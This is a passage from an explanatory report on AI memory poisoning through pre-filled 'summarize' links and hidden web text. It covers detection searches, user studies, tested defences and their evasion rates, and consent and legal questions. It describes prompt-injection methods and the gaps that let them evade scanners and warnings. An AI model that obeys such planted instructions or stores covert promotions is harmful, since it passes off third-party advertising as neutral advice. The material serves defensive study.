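√(0.65 × 0.35/20 + 0.20 × 0.80/20) ≈ 0.14

An approximate 95% range is 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or 18 to 72 points. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 1% probability of a gap this large in either direction if memory made no difference. With only five chats of each kind, a result of 3 against 1 would be a similar gap in percentage points, but the test would give a probability of 52%.

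The test still doesn't identify the cause, because the user may really have praised Norvale in an earlier chat or given details about the studio that make Norvale a good choice. The next step is to delete the suspected entry and its source, then run another 20 chats with memory on. If Norvale comes first in about 5 of them, the deleted material was probably responsible. If it still comes first in 12 or 13, there may be another copy or a genuine preference elsewhere.

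The test chats must not change memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats suit this because they don't create or update memories, even when they use existing ones. The user can choose a personalised temporary chat to test with memory on and an "Unpersonalized" one to test with memory off. The unpersonalized chat also excludes custom instructions and plugins, so a difference between the answers could come from those too.

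In Claude, the user can turn memory off from the "+" menu before sending the first message, but that chat stays in the history, and Claude may find it later when it searches past chats. Turning off "Search and reference chats" for the whole test prevents this. Chats with memory on can also create new topics, so the user should check the topic list between runs.

Google has been gradually releasing a switch that turns off Gemini's Personal Intelligence for one chat. Turning it off excludes past chats, saved instructions and connected apps together. Gemini can still use anything said earlier in the same chat, so the user should turn Personal Intelligence off at the start. If an assistant has no such switch, the user can use a second account with an empty memory as the "off" condition, preferably on the same plan and with the same model.

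It is best to alternate the two kinds of chat on the same day, so that a model update or a change in search results affects both. The user should also decide what to count before starting, because someone who looks through 40 answers for anything odd will probably find something.

Small effects take many more chats to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the user would need roughly 290 chats of each kind. Few people will run that many to check an entry they can delete in seconds. The comparison is more useful when nobody can find an entry but the answers still seem biased, or when a company needs to know whether a past purchase relied on biased advice.

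### Searching an organisation's email, Teams and click records

An organisation can start from the links instead of the memories. Microsoft has published three searches for customers of its Defender security products, covering links in emails, links in Teams messages, and records of users' clicks. The click search works only for customers with Safe Links, a feature that checks links when people open them.

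All three sample searches use the same test. They keep links whose domain contains the name of a major assistant or "openai", then decode the prompt in the link's "q" or "prompt" parameter. A link matches if the decoded prompt contains any of these words: "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite". The searches cover a week, and an analyst can extend them to 30 days.

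A match in email or Teams proves that someone at the organisation received or posted a message containing the link, though possibly nobody opened it. A match in the click records shows that a user clicked the link, but not that the assistant stored anything. The user may not have sent the prompt, or the model or a filter may have rejected the request. Checking the account's memory is the only way to confirm an entry, and the user may have deleted it since.

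The word list also catches harmless links. A librarian might share a link that opens an assistant with a question about how to cite a newspaper, or a teacher might share one with a question about the future of solar power. An analyst has to read the whole prompt to judge whether it is meant to change what the assistant does in later chats.

Requiring "remember" or "memory" together with one of the other five words would reduce false alarms, but it would be too strict. It would miss two of the seven promotional prompts that Microsoft printed, the event-planning service's prompt and the block of advertising, because they contain none of those five words.

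The original searches have gaps too. Their list of domains leaves out Meta AI and Mistral, which the LLMrefs package supports, and Google's AI Mode, for which Yesilyurt published a link format. They can also miss prompts in other languages or with different wording, such as "keep this company in mind". They may miss links that go through a shortening or tracking service, because the email then shows that service's address.

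The biggest gap is on the web, where someone who clicks the button on Norvale's blog may leave no trace in email or Teams. Microsoft suggests applying the same search logic to web proxy logs, records from users' computers and browser history. A proxy log helps only if it contains the full address, because the domain alone doesn't include the prompt. None of these searches finds a prompt that someone copied and pasted, or instructions in the text of a web page, shared file or comment. They usually can't cover activity on a personal phone either.

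The 30-day limit matters because an entry can last much longer than the record of the click. An empty search result therefore doesn't rule out a click more than 30 days ago.

After a match, the security team will usually need the user's help. In Claude, for example, Anthropic doesn't let an organisation's owners view or edit members' individual memories. Investigators can also find memory entries in data exports, but the audit log doesn't record members' changes to their memories. A copy of the suspicious entry made before deletion may be the only convenient record of its wording.

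It is better for affected users to delete a planted entry before an owner turns memory off for everyone, unless the risk is serious enough to justify an immediate stop. Turning memory off stops Claude from using the entries but does not delete them, and members can no longer view or remove them in their settings. If the owner later turns memory back on, the planted entry could return with the rest.

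### Whether people notice a bad entry

All of this assumes that people will recognise a bad entry when they see it. The *MemoSync* study is the closest evidence, although it tested ordinary coding memories, not planted ones. Zhang and colleagues divided 132 people into three groups of 44 and had them build two web applications with a coding agent over four sessions, which took a median of about two hours and ten minutes in total.

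In one group, the agent managed its own memory, and participants could read a summary and request changes in conversation. Another group shared a plain text file with the agent and could edit it directly. The third used MemoSync, which prompted them to approve new memories, showed which memories the agent would use for each request, and afterwards reported whether the agent had followed those memories.

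After each session, participants saw the stored entries and rated how completely the agent remembered each one. The MemoSync group scored 94% for accuracy, the group with automatic memory 87% and the group with the text file 76%, even though the text file group could read and edit everything. Zhang and colleagues think participants lost track of the file as it grew.

People also rarely looked unless something prompted them. Over the four sessions, participants with automatic memory checked it about seven times on average, and those with the text file about nine times. Both groups averaged less than one change. The MemoSync group averaged about 70 checks and 25 changes, yet didn't report a higher workload. In the earlier interviews, ten of the 12 developers said they normally checked memory only when results went wrong. Waiting for bad results is a poor way to catch a planted preference, because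 a recommendation for Norvale can look reasonable.

The accuracy score measures how well people kept track of what an agent had stored, but not how well they would spot an entry that shouldn't be there. Every entry in the questionnaire was really in memory, so the correct answer was always the highest rating. A participant who trusted everything could have scored 100%, apart from separate attention checks. A direct test could add one planted preference to a list of perhaps 50 genuine memories and count how many users delete it without being warned.

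Zhang and colleagues also had nine developers use MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One developer wrote a paper while the agent worked, and returned to find that the system had flagged a memory the agent hadn't followed. The developer said the mistake would previously have gone unnoticed. But several participants wanted fewer requests for approval, and one thought the system should save an explicitly stated preference immediately. A request to remember Norvale that arrives through a link looks the same to the assistant as such a preference.

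## What platforms can do to block, label and limit memory entries

Users rarely check what an assistant has stored, so the companies that build assistants have to do much of the work of stopping planted entries. They can act when a link opens, before the assistant saves an entry, while the entry is in storage, when the system retrieves it, and when the user sees the answer.

Most published defences accept instructions in the user's own message and restrict text from anywhere else. These defences are suited to the white text on Norvale's blog, which reaches the assistant as part of a web page, but not to Norvale's button, which puts the company's words in the user's message.

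The experiments have the same gap. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can write in the user's name, as does *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), a study of source labels in agents' memory. In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker controls only the attached material. These results therefore apply to hidden text, and we can only infer from each defence's design what it would do against a link.

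When a link fills in the chat box, the platform's own web page takes the prompt from the link's address, so the page can record that the user didn't type it. OpenAI's fix for automatic sending already used a browser header that indicates whether a request came from another website. If the platform stored the prompt's origin with the message, it could treat the prompt as a third party's text even after the user pressed send. The record would be incomplete, because a link opened from a mail program may look like an address the user typed, and copying the prompt into a new chat would remove the label.

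### When a link opens

If the platform shows the prompt and waits for the user to send it, a user who reads it can object. The platform can make this easier by removing invisible characters, displaying the whole prompt, and noting that another website wrote it. It could also highlight any request to change memory.

A stricter rule would be to save nothing from a message that arrived through a link. The user would still get the summary, and could type "remember this" afterwards. This seems an easy and effective defence against buttons like Norvale's, because website owners have few honest reasons to write to a visitor's AI memory. The rule would also have to cover processes such as ChatGPT's dreaming, which could otherwise save the request from the chat later.

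ChatGPT could open outside links in a temporary chat by default. This protection would end if the user saved the chat, because according to OpenAI it then becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT may use for personalisation.

None of these measures affects hidden text in a page, which the assistant reads only after the user has sent an ordinary request.

### Before the system writes an entry

Asking the user to approve each new entry is one of the few defences that cover both buttons and white text, because the user sees the proposed entry in either case. Someone who has just asked for a summary may well wonder why the assistant is about to save Norvale as a trusted source.

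The weakness is that people may approve requests without reading them. Motwani tested this with a simulated user and agents that asked for approval before using a memory from an outside document. With Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, 5% of planted items succeeded when the user approved one harmful request in ten, and 15% succeeded when the user approved half. The rate rose to 4% with GPT-6.1 Terra but stayed below 1% with the other four models, because they seldom or never tried to act on such memories and so rarely triggered a request for approval. Motwani also cites field studies of browser security warnings, in which the share of people who clicked through varied widely and was sometimes high.

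Platforms could also refuse all memory writes while outside content is in the context. If applied strictly, this rule would stop the white text. It might also happen to stop many share buttons, since the assistant has to open the blog post to summarise it. But the rule would fail if the assistant saved the entry before opening the post, or if the link contained only the memory request and so brought in no outside content.

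The rule would also annoy users. Someone reading a recipe with an assistant might mention a nut allergy and expect the assistant to remember it. To allow this, the platform would have to distinguish the user's words from the recipe's, and it would then be trusting whatever is in the user's message again.

### Warnings and markers in *Hidden in Memory*

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the text the model receives:

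- **Plain warning.** The system prompt tells the model not to form memories because of instructions in outside content.
- **Optimised warning.** A program called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the warning to deal with attacks that got past earlier versions.
- **Marking.** Tags around outside content label it as untrusted, and a strict reminder tells the model not to form memories from anything inside them.
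- **Plain warning with marking.** The model receives both.

The team first used the same optimised attack text as in its main experiment. It then repeated the search for attack text with access to the defended prompt, so the attack could adapt to each defence. The table shows injection rates for the 500 goals about the assistant's behaviour, such as a false preference. Each pair lists the rate for the fixed attack first, then the rate for the adapted one.

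| Model | No defence, fixed attack | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Plain warning with marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
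| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The plain warning barely helped four of the models, but it stopped every attempt on Gemini, which had stored 88.6% of the entries without it. With the optimised warning, no model's rate exceeded 6.2% against the fixed attack, but adapting the attack raised Kimi's rate from 6.2% to 64.6% and DeepSeek's from 0.4% to 25.2%. (The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek, but two of its tables give 25.2%.) A company that had tested only the fixed attack would have badly overestimated its protection.

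In several cases, such as marking on DeepSeek, the adapted attack did worse than the fixed one. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher number in each pair is the better guide to the risk.

Marking protected Kimi well, even against the adapted attack, but gave little protection to DeepSeek or GPT-5.4. The optimised warning worked better for those two. The team combined marking only with the plain warning, so combining it with the optimised warning would be an obvious next step.

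The plain and optimised warnings did not stop the models from saving things when users directly asked them to, which a memory feature must do to be useful. But the prompt behind Norvale's button is also a direct request in the user's message, so it would probably get past these warnings. Marking has the same limitation, because it tags only attached content, not what appears to be the user's own prompt.

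### Scanners and probes

Pulipaka and colleagues also had separate language models scan each document before the assistant read it, to find and remove the hostile passage. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the passage.

Activation probes are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a document. The team measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

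Probes need access to the model's internals, so normally only the company running the model can use them. They also don't transfer easily from one model to another. A simple way of matching two models' activations gave near-random scores, between 0.48 and 0.54. A more careful alignment raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85, close to those of probes trained on the target model in the same comparison.

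Even a good detector would raise many false alarms on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million. If a detector flagged 1% of clean pages, it would flag about 10,000 of them for every 8 poisoned pages it could catch. That might be acceptable if the assistant only declined to save anything from flagged pages, but it would be far too many warnings to show users.

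A company could also run a scanner on prompts from links. The scanner would need information showing that the text came from a link, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish Norvale's request to remember something from an identical request by a user.

Scanners also have trouble with plain falsehoods. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added false statements to the memories in LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. In one case the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted conversation gave the number as 15. The memory system screened every entry in four stages, and in another test it had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections. It rejected none of the 360 false entries. Although these made up only 1.2% of the memory, accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

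Karunanidhi made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knew the questions and could phrase the false statements to match them. Still, it is easy to see why the screening failed, since the wording of a sentence about playlists doesn't show that the number is wrong. A claim that Norvale makes the fewest invoicing errors would be just as hard to reject without checking it.

### A policy that scores each entry

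*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a defence that considers an entry's source as well as its wording. The team sent five memory agents, each running on four models, emails and calendar invitations containing disguised instructions and false information. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks, and the planted memories changed their behaviour in about 60% of cases.

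The defence, AM-Sentry, has three policies for admitting entries and an optional screen for retrieved entries. The lightest policy has a model decide whether an entry would be useful later. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, this policy admitted about 97% of the attacks.

The middle policy has the model give each entry four scores between 0 and 1, which a fixed rule then combines:

usefulness = 0.6 × future relevance + 0.4 × reliability

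risk = type × (1 − origin)

The system admits an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. For type, an instruction scores 1, a preference 0.5 and a fact 0. For origin, a statement by the user scores 1 and an untrusted email scores 0.2. Applied to Norvale, the risk formula gives these results:

| Candidate entry | Type | Origin | Risk | Passes the risk test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
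| An instruction to recommend Norvale, from an untrusted email | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| A statement that the user prefers Norvale, from the same email | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Yes |
| An instruction to recommend Norvale, from a pre-filled link | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The link's instruction has a risk of zero because the system would score it as the user's own statement. The formula also has a gap for outside content. A preference can never score above 0.5 for risk, even if its origin is unknown, so only the usefulness test can keep it out. With scores of 0.5 for relevance and reliability, its usefulness would be 0.5, which is enough to pass. This may partly explain why the middle policy performed poorly. With GPT-5.4-mini, the best result Torres and colleagues report is that 71% of attacks still got in.

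The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and rejects an entry outright if the model flags it as potentially harmful, for example because it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first. Under this policy, three of the four models admitted 15% of the attacks on average. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, admitted 77%, apparently because it couldn't handle the detailed format.

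This policy might also stop the button's request, because the test for harm doesn't depend only on the source. But it might then reject a request from a user who really wants the assistant to favour a certain supplier.

Adding the retrieval screen to the strictest policy reduced successful attacks to below 12% on average for the three more capable models and to 20% for Llama. The defenses made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested this by having the agents answer questions and carry out tasks based on a simulated working week. For the agent they describe in most detail, the score for how closely answers matched the correct ones stayed about the same with DeepSeek. With the other models, it fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the retrieval screen or the strictest policy. Llama's score fell more because the model blocked legitimate memories even under the lightest policy.

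The simulated week may leave out many things people want an assistant to remember, and the team chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. The attackers also didn't adapt to AM-Sentry. Given what happened to the optimised warnings on Kimi, the 12% figure should be treated as a result for unprepared attackers only.

### Source labels and expiry dates

A provenance record lets the system tell where an entry came from after the original page or chat has left the context. The record has to be separate from the entry's text, because a summary can make a website's claim look like the user's opinion. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore bases an entry's authority on data the platform keeps, however safe the summary sounds.

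Motwani tested whether showing such labels to the model is enough. The experiment simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant that handled payments, billing contacts and reports for invented companies. Six models each faced 150 items planted in outside documents. In one condition, the model saw a label on every entry but could ignore it. In another, the program around the model enforced the labels, so an untrusted entry could not lead to an action without the user's approval.

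The first three columns of results show how often a planted item later caused a wrong action. The last column shows how often a model that could see the labels used an untrusted entry to prepare a draft when it had no trusted one.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Used in drafts, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
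| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 9% |

Labels alone almost eliminated wrong actions with four of the models, but GPT-6.1 Terra and Llama often ignored them. Enforcement removed most of the difference between the models. When both a trusted and an untrusted entry were available and the model used one, it was the trusted entry in all 990 cases.

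Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used an untrusted entry to make a payment, but it used one in almost half of the drafts. The draft results are more relevant to planted recommendations because recommending Norvale, like writing a draft, has no effect until the user acts on it. The enforcement rules apply to actions, so they would allow a biased recommendation unless the platform extended them to advice.

**Effect on ordinary requests.** With label enforcement on and no attacker present, the models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% with no defence. The drop came from legitimate facts in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. The user had to confirm or supply each fact once, and the system then treated it as the user's own statement. The test had 15 such facts in 105 requests, which accounts for the missing 14%. Someone whose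 assistant relied on more outside facts would get more questions. The simulated user always answered correctly, which a real user might not.

Labels that the system showed but didn't enforce could be even more of a nuisance. With these labels, Gemini completed only 70% of requests without asking the user. The system merged trusted and untrusted entries on the same topic and gave the result the lower trust level. The user's answer therefore became untrusted in the next merge, and Gemini asked for it again. About half of its questions were about something the user had already told it.

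**Expiry.** Untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, which limited how long a planted entry could stay in memory before a relevant request came up. Legitimate facts expired too. With enforcement, Llama could not find the detail it needed in 4% of requests, compared with none without a defence. Expiry would be more effective against a promotion meant to influence purchases over years than against one aimed at next week's purchase.

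**Removal.** At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the models had saved were still in memory, because the notes didn't record their source. With labels, none remained. Motwani didn't count how many legitimate memories from the same sessions were also removed.

This design could worsen the problem of entries planted through links, because the system would label them as the user's statements. They would never expire, would take priority over anything from an outside document, and would remain even if Norvale's blog post were withdrawn. A separate label for text from links would solve these problems. If the label included the website that supplied the link, a platform that discovered a campaign could remove its entries from every affected account.

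### When an entry comes back

The system can also rank entries from untrusted sources lower when it searches memory. Karunanidhi studied a system that adds two terms:

score = a × similarity + b × trust

The weights a and b set how much each term counts. An untrusted entry ranks above a trusted one if its similarity advantage exceeds the trust penalty divided by a. At the system's default settings, this threshold was 0.175. The false entries were worded like the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect.

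Karunanidhi then increased the penalty to 0.245, with a at 0.45. The threshold became

0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 0.54

which was enough to beat the false entries. In a memory where most of the untrusted content was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the search did not return a single useful entry for any of 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%. A user who has collected notes on invoicing software from reviews and websites could lose most of them this way. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the space that untrusted entries can take up instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

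AM-Sentry's retrieval screen uses a model to check each entry before the agent sees it. The screen drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, make claims nobody can verify, or contain instructions. Instructions from trusted sources can stay, which would again include the request from Norvale's button.

A platform can also tell the model to treat memories as information, not orders. This doesn't depend on where an entry came from, so it would help against both routes when an entry says to recommend Norvale first. It would help less when an entry says the user trusts Norvale, because *PersistBench* found that models often adjust factual answers to suit stored beliefs. A more specific rule could be to use stored opinions about a company only when the user asks for their usual choice, and to ignore them when the user asks for a comparison.

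### Showing which entry influenced an answer

If all the earlier defences fail, the assistant can still disclose the memory it used. This also works for both routes, because a note under the answer can list an entry however it got into memory.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes OpenAI's January 2026 release notes: "any past chat used to answer your question now appears as a source". Users can mark a source as relevant or not relevant and correct or delete a saved memory from the list of sources, but the list can be incomplete.

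The sources disappear when someone shares the conversation through a link. If the finance chief sent the analysis of cloud suppliers to colleagues this way, they would not see that a memory had influenced it. They might be more likely than the finance chief to question an entry about Relecloud, since they would not assume it was their own preference.

A more useful note would include the entry's source as well as its content. For example, it could read "Saved from a link on Norvale's website in March" instead of "saved memory". The platform can provide this only if it recorded the source when it saved the entry.

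### What companies say they have deployed

Microsoft gives the most explicit list of protections against memory poisoning. It says Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services block known patterns of prompt injection, separate the user's instructions from outside content, let users see and control their memories, and monitor for new attacks. Separating instructions from content helps with hidden text, but a link's prompt would be treated as the user's instruction. Filtering could catch that prompt if its wording matched a known pattern. Microsoft doesn't publish detection rates for either type of attack.

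OpenAI has described changes to stop links from sending prompts automatically. Its help page on memory explains how to view, correct and delete what ChatGPT has stored, but doesn't describe a safeguard against entries from third parties. Some users can also see a version history of their saved memories, which could help them find out when an entry appeared.

The table compares these statements with what outsiders have found. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the live websites with documents that had already worked in the laboratory, so their counts are not general success rates.

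| Company | Main protections it describes | Outside tests with hidden text | Outside tests with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Filtering, separation of outside content, memory controls, monitoring | Varonis got instructions from a web page into the personal Copilot's memory | Varonis found that ordinary links waited for the user by August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Protection against automatic sending, memory controls, sources under answers | ChatGPT stored 24 of 25 planted entries | Tenable found that an early fix had failed; links waited by January 2026 |
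| Anthropic | A complete list of memory topics that users can edit | Claude stored 24 of 25 | Oasis Security and Luz found flaws that Anthropic has fixed |
| Google | Memory controls and a label on some answers that used saved information | Gemini stored 16 of 25 | Sources conflict on whether links work |
| Perplexity | Not established | Not established | Accepts prompts from links; protection not established |

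ChatGPT saved the 24 entries after OpenAI's December 2025 fix for Radware's attack, so the fix did not block all memory writes triggered by documents. Nobody appears to have repeated these live tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer memory designs.

The tests with links mainly checked whether a prompt ran without the user's approval. They didn't measure how often an assistant saved a company as a trusted source after the user pressed send. A tester could measure this by giving new accounts the same request, half through a link and half in the text of a page, and comparing what each assistant stored.

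## Consent, disclosure and the rules that apply

When a reader sends Norvale's prompt, the request to remember the company is in the chat box. Marketers and security researchers disagree about whether sending the prompt amounts to consent.

In Search Engine Land, Markee argues that most AI buttons contain prompts that people can read, edit or ignore, so using one is closer to bookmarking a site than to prompt injection. Markee adds that the resulting memory entry affects only the person who clicked, but rejects invisible instructions because they cross the line "from user experience into deception".

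Microsoft compares the practice to adware because the entries stay with the user, keep promoting a brand and arrive "without clear user awareness or informed consent". Reflectiz accepts leading questions and flattering descriptions as aggressive marketing, but objects to links that permanently change an assistant's memory without the user's knowledge or consent.

A planted memory entry is only partly like a bookmark or adware. Like a bookmark, it affects one person, but a bookmark does nothing until that person opens it. A memory entry can influence an answer when the user hasn't mentioned the site, and it may include the site owner's opinion of it. Adware installs a program, whereas a planted entry is usually a sentence the user can delete once they find it. But the entry can make a promotion look like the assistant's own advice, while adware's pop-ups look like advertising.

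Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, likens the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become "big business". The motive is similar, but search-engine optimisation targets a shared ranking that the search company can correct for everyone, while these entries are scattered across private accounts.

Markee points out that an entry affects only one user, which is a good answer to the fear that buttons corrupt AI models for everyone. But that user still needed to consent to the entry.

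### A labelled button, a summary button and invisible text

The two sides agree more than their language suggests, as three cases show.

| Case | What the user could see | What the user probably understood | Informed agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button labelled "Remember this site" | The label and the prompt | The assistant will keep something about the site | Mostly, if the prompt matches the label |
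| A "Summarize" button with an added memory request | A label about a summary, and the full prompt if the assistant waits | The assistant will write a summary | Only if the user read and understood the whole prompt |
| Invisible text on a page | Neither the request nor a label | Nothing about memory | No |

The bookmark comparison works well for "Remember this site". Google has a similar feature, preferred sources, which lets people choose sites they want to see more often in Search. People who use it know they are setting a preference. In April 2026, Google's *Latest documentation updates* announced translated buttons that publishers can download to promote the feature. In May, Google began extending it to AI Overviews (the generated summaries in search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search).

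But even an honest label can leave out part of what the user is agreeing to. Someone who clicks "Remember this site" has probably agreed to store Norvale's name. They may not expect the prompt to add that Norvale is the most trustworthy source on invoicing, or realize that this could change which products the assistant recommends.

Most of the disagreement is about the "Summarize" button. A prompt from the food site Platter Talk asks the assistant to summarize an air fryer cod recipe and then associate the site with expertise in such recipes "for future reference". Markee approves of the prompt because users can see and change it, but also advises that users should be able to see exactly what a button does. A button whose label mentions only a summary may not meet that standard, even if the prompt is visible.

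Markee lists five signs of real prompt injection: the text is hidden, the user hasn't consented to it, and it is meant to override the system's instructions, bias recommendations, and change future responses without the user's intent. Platter Talk's prompt isn't hidden and isn't meant to override anything, but it is meant to affect later answers. Whether the user intended that depends on what they understood when they pressed send.

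Nobody appears to have published a test of that understanding. A researcher could have people use a "Summarize" button and then ask what they expect the assistant to remember. If most of them mention only the summary, the visible prompt has not informed them, even though they could have read it. People have even less chance to read the prompt when the assistant sends it automatically.

A user's consent makes it legitimate to store a claim of authority, but it doesn't make the claim accurate. Someone could knowingly store a false claim that a website gives the best investment advice. Conversely, Norvale might really be an excellent source on invoicing, and planting that claim would still bypass the user. An error about cod recipes would do little harm, but Microsoft's examples included health and finance sites, where a false claim of expertise could do serious harm.

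An entry could avoid much of this problem by recording only what happened, for example that the user chose to save Norvale's site on a certain date. That record would be true whether or not Norvale deserved trust.

### Google's spam policy

In May 2026 Google expanded its definition of search spam. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that the old wording covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's Search systems "into ranking content highly". The current wording also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

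Google described the 15 May change as a clarification that its spam policies apply to all of Google Search, including generated responses. PPC Land (2026) also reports that the update introduced no new rules. The article lists "inauthentic mentions" among the existing rules, but Google's policy page has no category with that name.

The definition begins "In the context of Google Search". This matters for Norvale because a button that writes to ChatGPT's memory is meant to influence another company's product and leaves Google's results unchanged. Markee sees no clear way for Google to penalise a site for this, and the new wording doesn't seem to provide one.

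Yesilyurt published a link format for buttons that open AI Mode. A prompt in one of these links that tells AI Mode to favour a website could fall within the new wording, because AI Mode is part of Google Search. The same prompt sent to the separate Gemini app probably wouldn't.

Norvale's white text may also break Google's rules. Google prohibits hidden text that a site uses solely to manipulate search engines, and gives white text on a white background as an example. Norvale could argue that it wrote the text for assistants such as ChatGPT, but Google's systems can read the same page and might have trouble identifying which AI system the text was for.

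Google's ban on "malicious practices" might cover a mislabelled button that opens ChatGPT. The ban applies to practices that create a "mismatch between user expectations and the actual outcome" and lead to a negative and deceptive experience, which arguably describes a summary button that also changes an assistant's memory. But Google's examples differ from this case because they all affect the visitor's own device or browser. They are malware, unwanted software and pages that interfere with the browser's back button.

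Google added the back-button example only in April 2026, so the list can grow. Google also says it may act against any type of spam it detects. The same month, it announced that it may use spam reports from the public to take manual action against a site. A competitor could therefore report Norvale's button, but Google does not appear to have announced a penalty for such buttons.

### What the MITRE and OWASP classifications establish

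Microsoft and Reflectiz both cite MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, in support of their case. MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation. The catalogue's entry on memory describes adversaries using prompt injection to store malicious instructions or promote a "hidden agenda".

MITRE created this entry in September 2025, more than four months before Microsoft published its study of promotional buttons. Microsoft then matched the buttons to the entry, which is reasonable and gives security teams a common name and number for the technique. But the entry contains no test for whether a user consented. It also attributes the technique to an adversary, whereas Microsoft describes the companies it found as legitimate businesses.

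MITRE rates the maturity of each technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". In July 2026 it rated memory poisoning "Demonstrated". It rated tampering with the code of an agent's tools "Realized", citing a fake email tool that secretly copied users' messages to an attacker. The lower rating for memory poisoning is consistent with Microsoft's study, which counted only attempts.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its top ten for AI agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, illustrates the risk with an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers at Cisco showed that a developer could copy a software project, approve the installation of the packages it needed, and end up with hostile instructions in the agent's memory.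 The instructions persisted across sessions, projects and restarts. Anthropic later removed user memories from the agent's system prompt, which closed the route Cisco had found.

This attack is much more serious than a request to remember a recipe site, but it raises a similar consent problem. The developer approved an installation without knowing it would change the agent's memory. OWASP still describes the result as poisoning, so approving an action doesn't mean agreeing to its hidden effects.

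OWASP's community-driven lists help developers set priorities, but a place on one doesn't show that an attack is common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection again ranked first in August on OWASP's separate list for language models, although few recorded incidents involved it. Neither OWASP nor MITRE decides whether a company has broken the law.

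### Deceptive practices and undisclosed advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product or service. The practice can be an omission, and the commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

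A "Summarize" label that leaves out the memory request could well meet the first condition. Norvale would reply that the full prompt was in the chat box. But the policy statement warns that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and a button's label works much like a headline. Norvale's reply would be stronger if the memory request came first in a short prompt than if it followed several lines about the summary.

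Materiality is harder to predict. If Norvale tested the labels "Summarize" and "Summarize and remember Norvale" and far fewer people clicked the second, the information missing from the first probably mattered to them, and the test could be used as evidence against Norvale. The commission would still have to connect that information to a choice about a product or service, such as which invoicing software to buy.

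A claim that the practice is unfair would need different evidence. Under the law, the injury must be substantial, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, but no one has published measurements of losses from these buttons.

The commission's 2015 statement on deceptively formatted advertisements treats promotional messages as deceptive if they mislead people into thinking they are independent or come from someone other than the advertiser. The assistant's later recommendation of Norvale could give that impression. But the assistant would have written it, perhaps using other sources as well, so it may not count as Norvale's advertisement.

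This rule fits the security company in Reflectiz's article better, because its button offered a second opinion but requested a summary of the company's own blog post.

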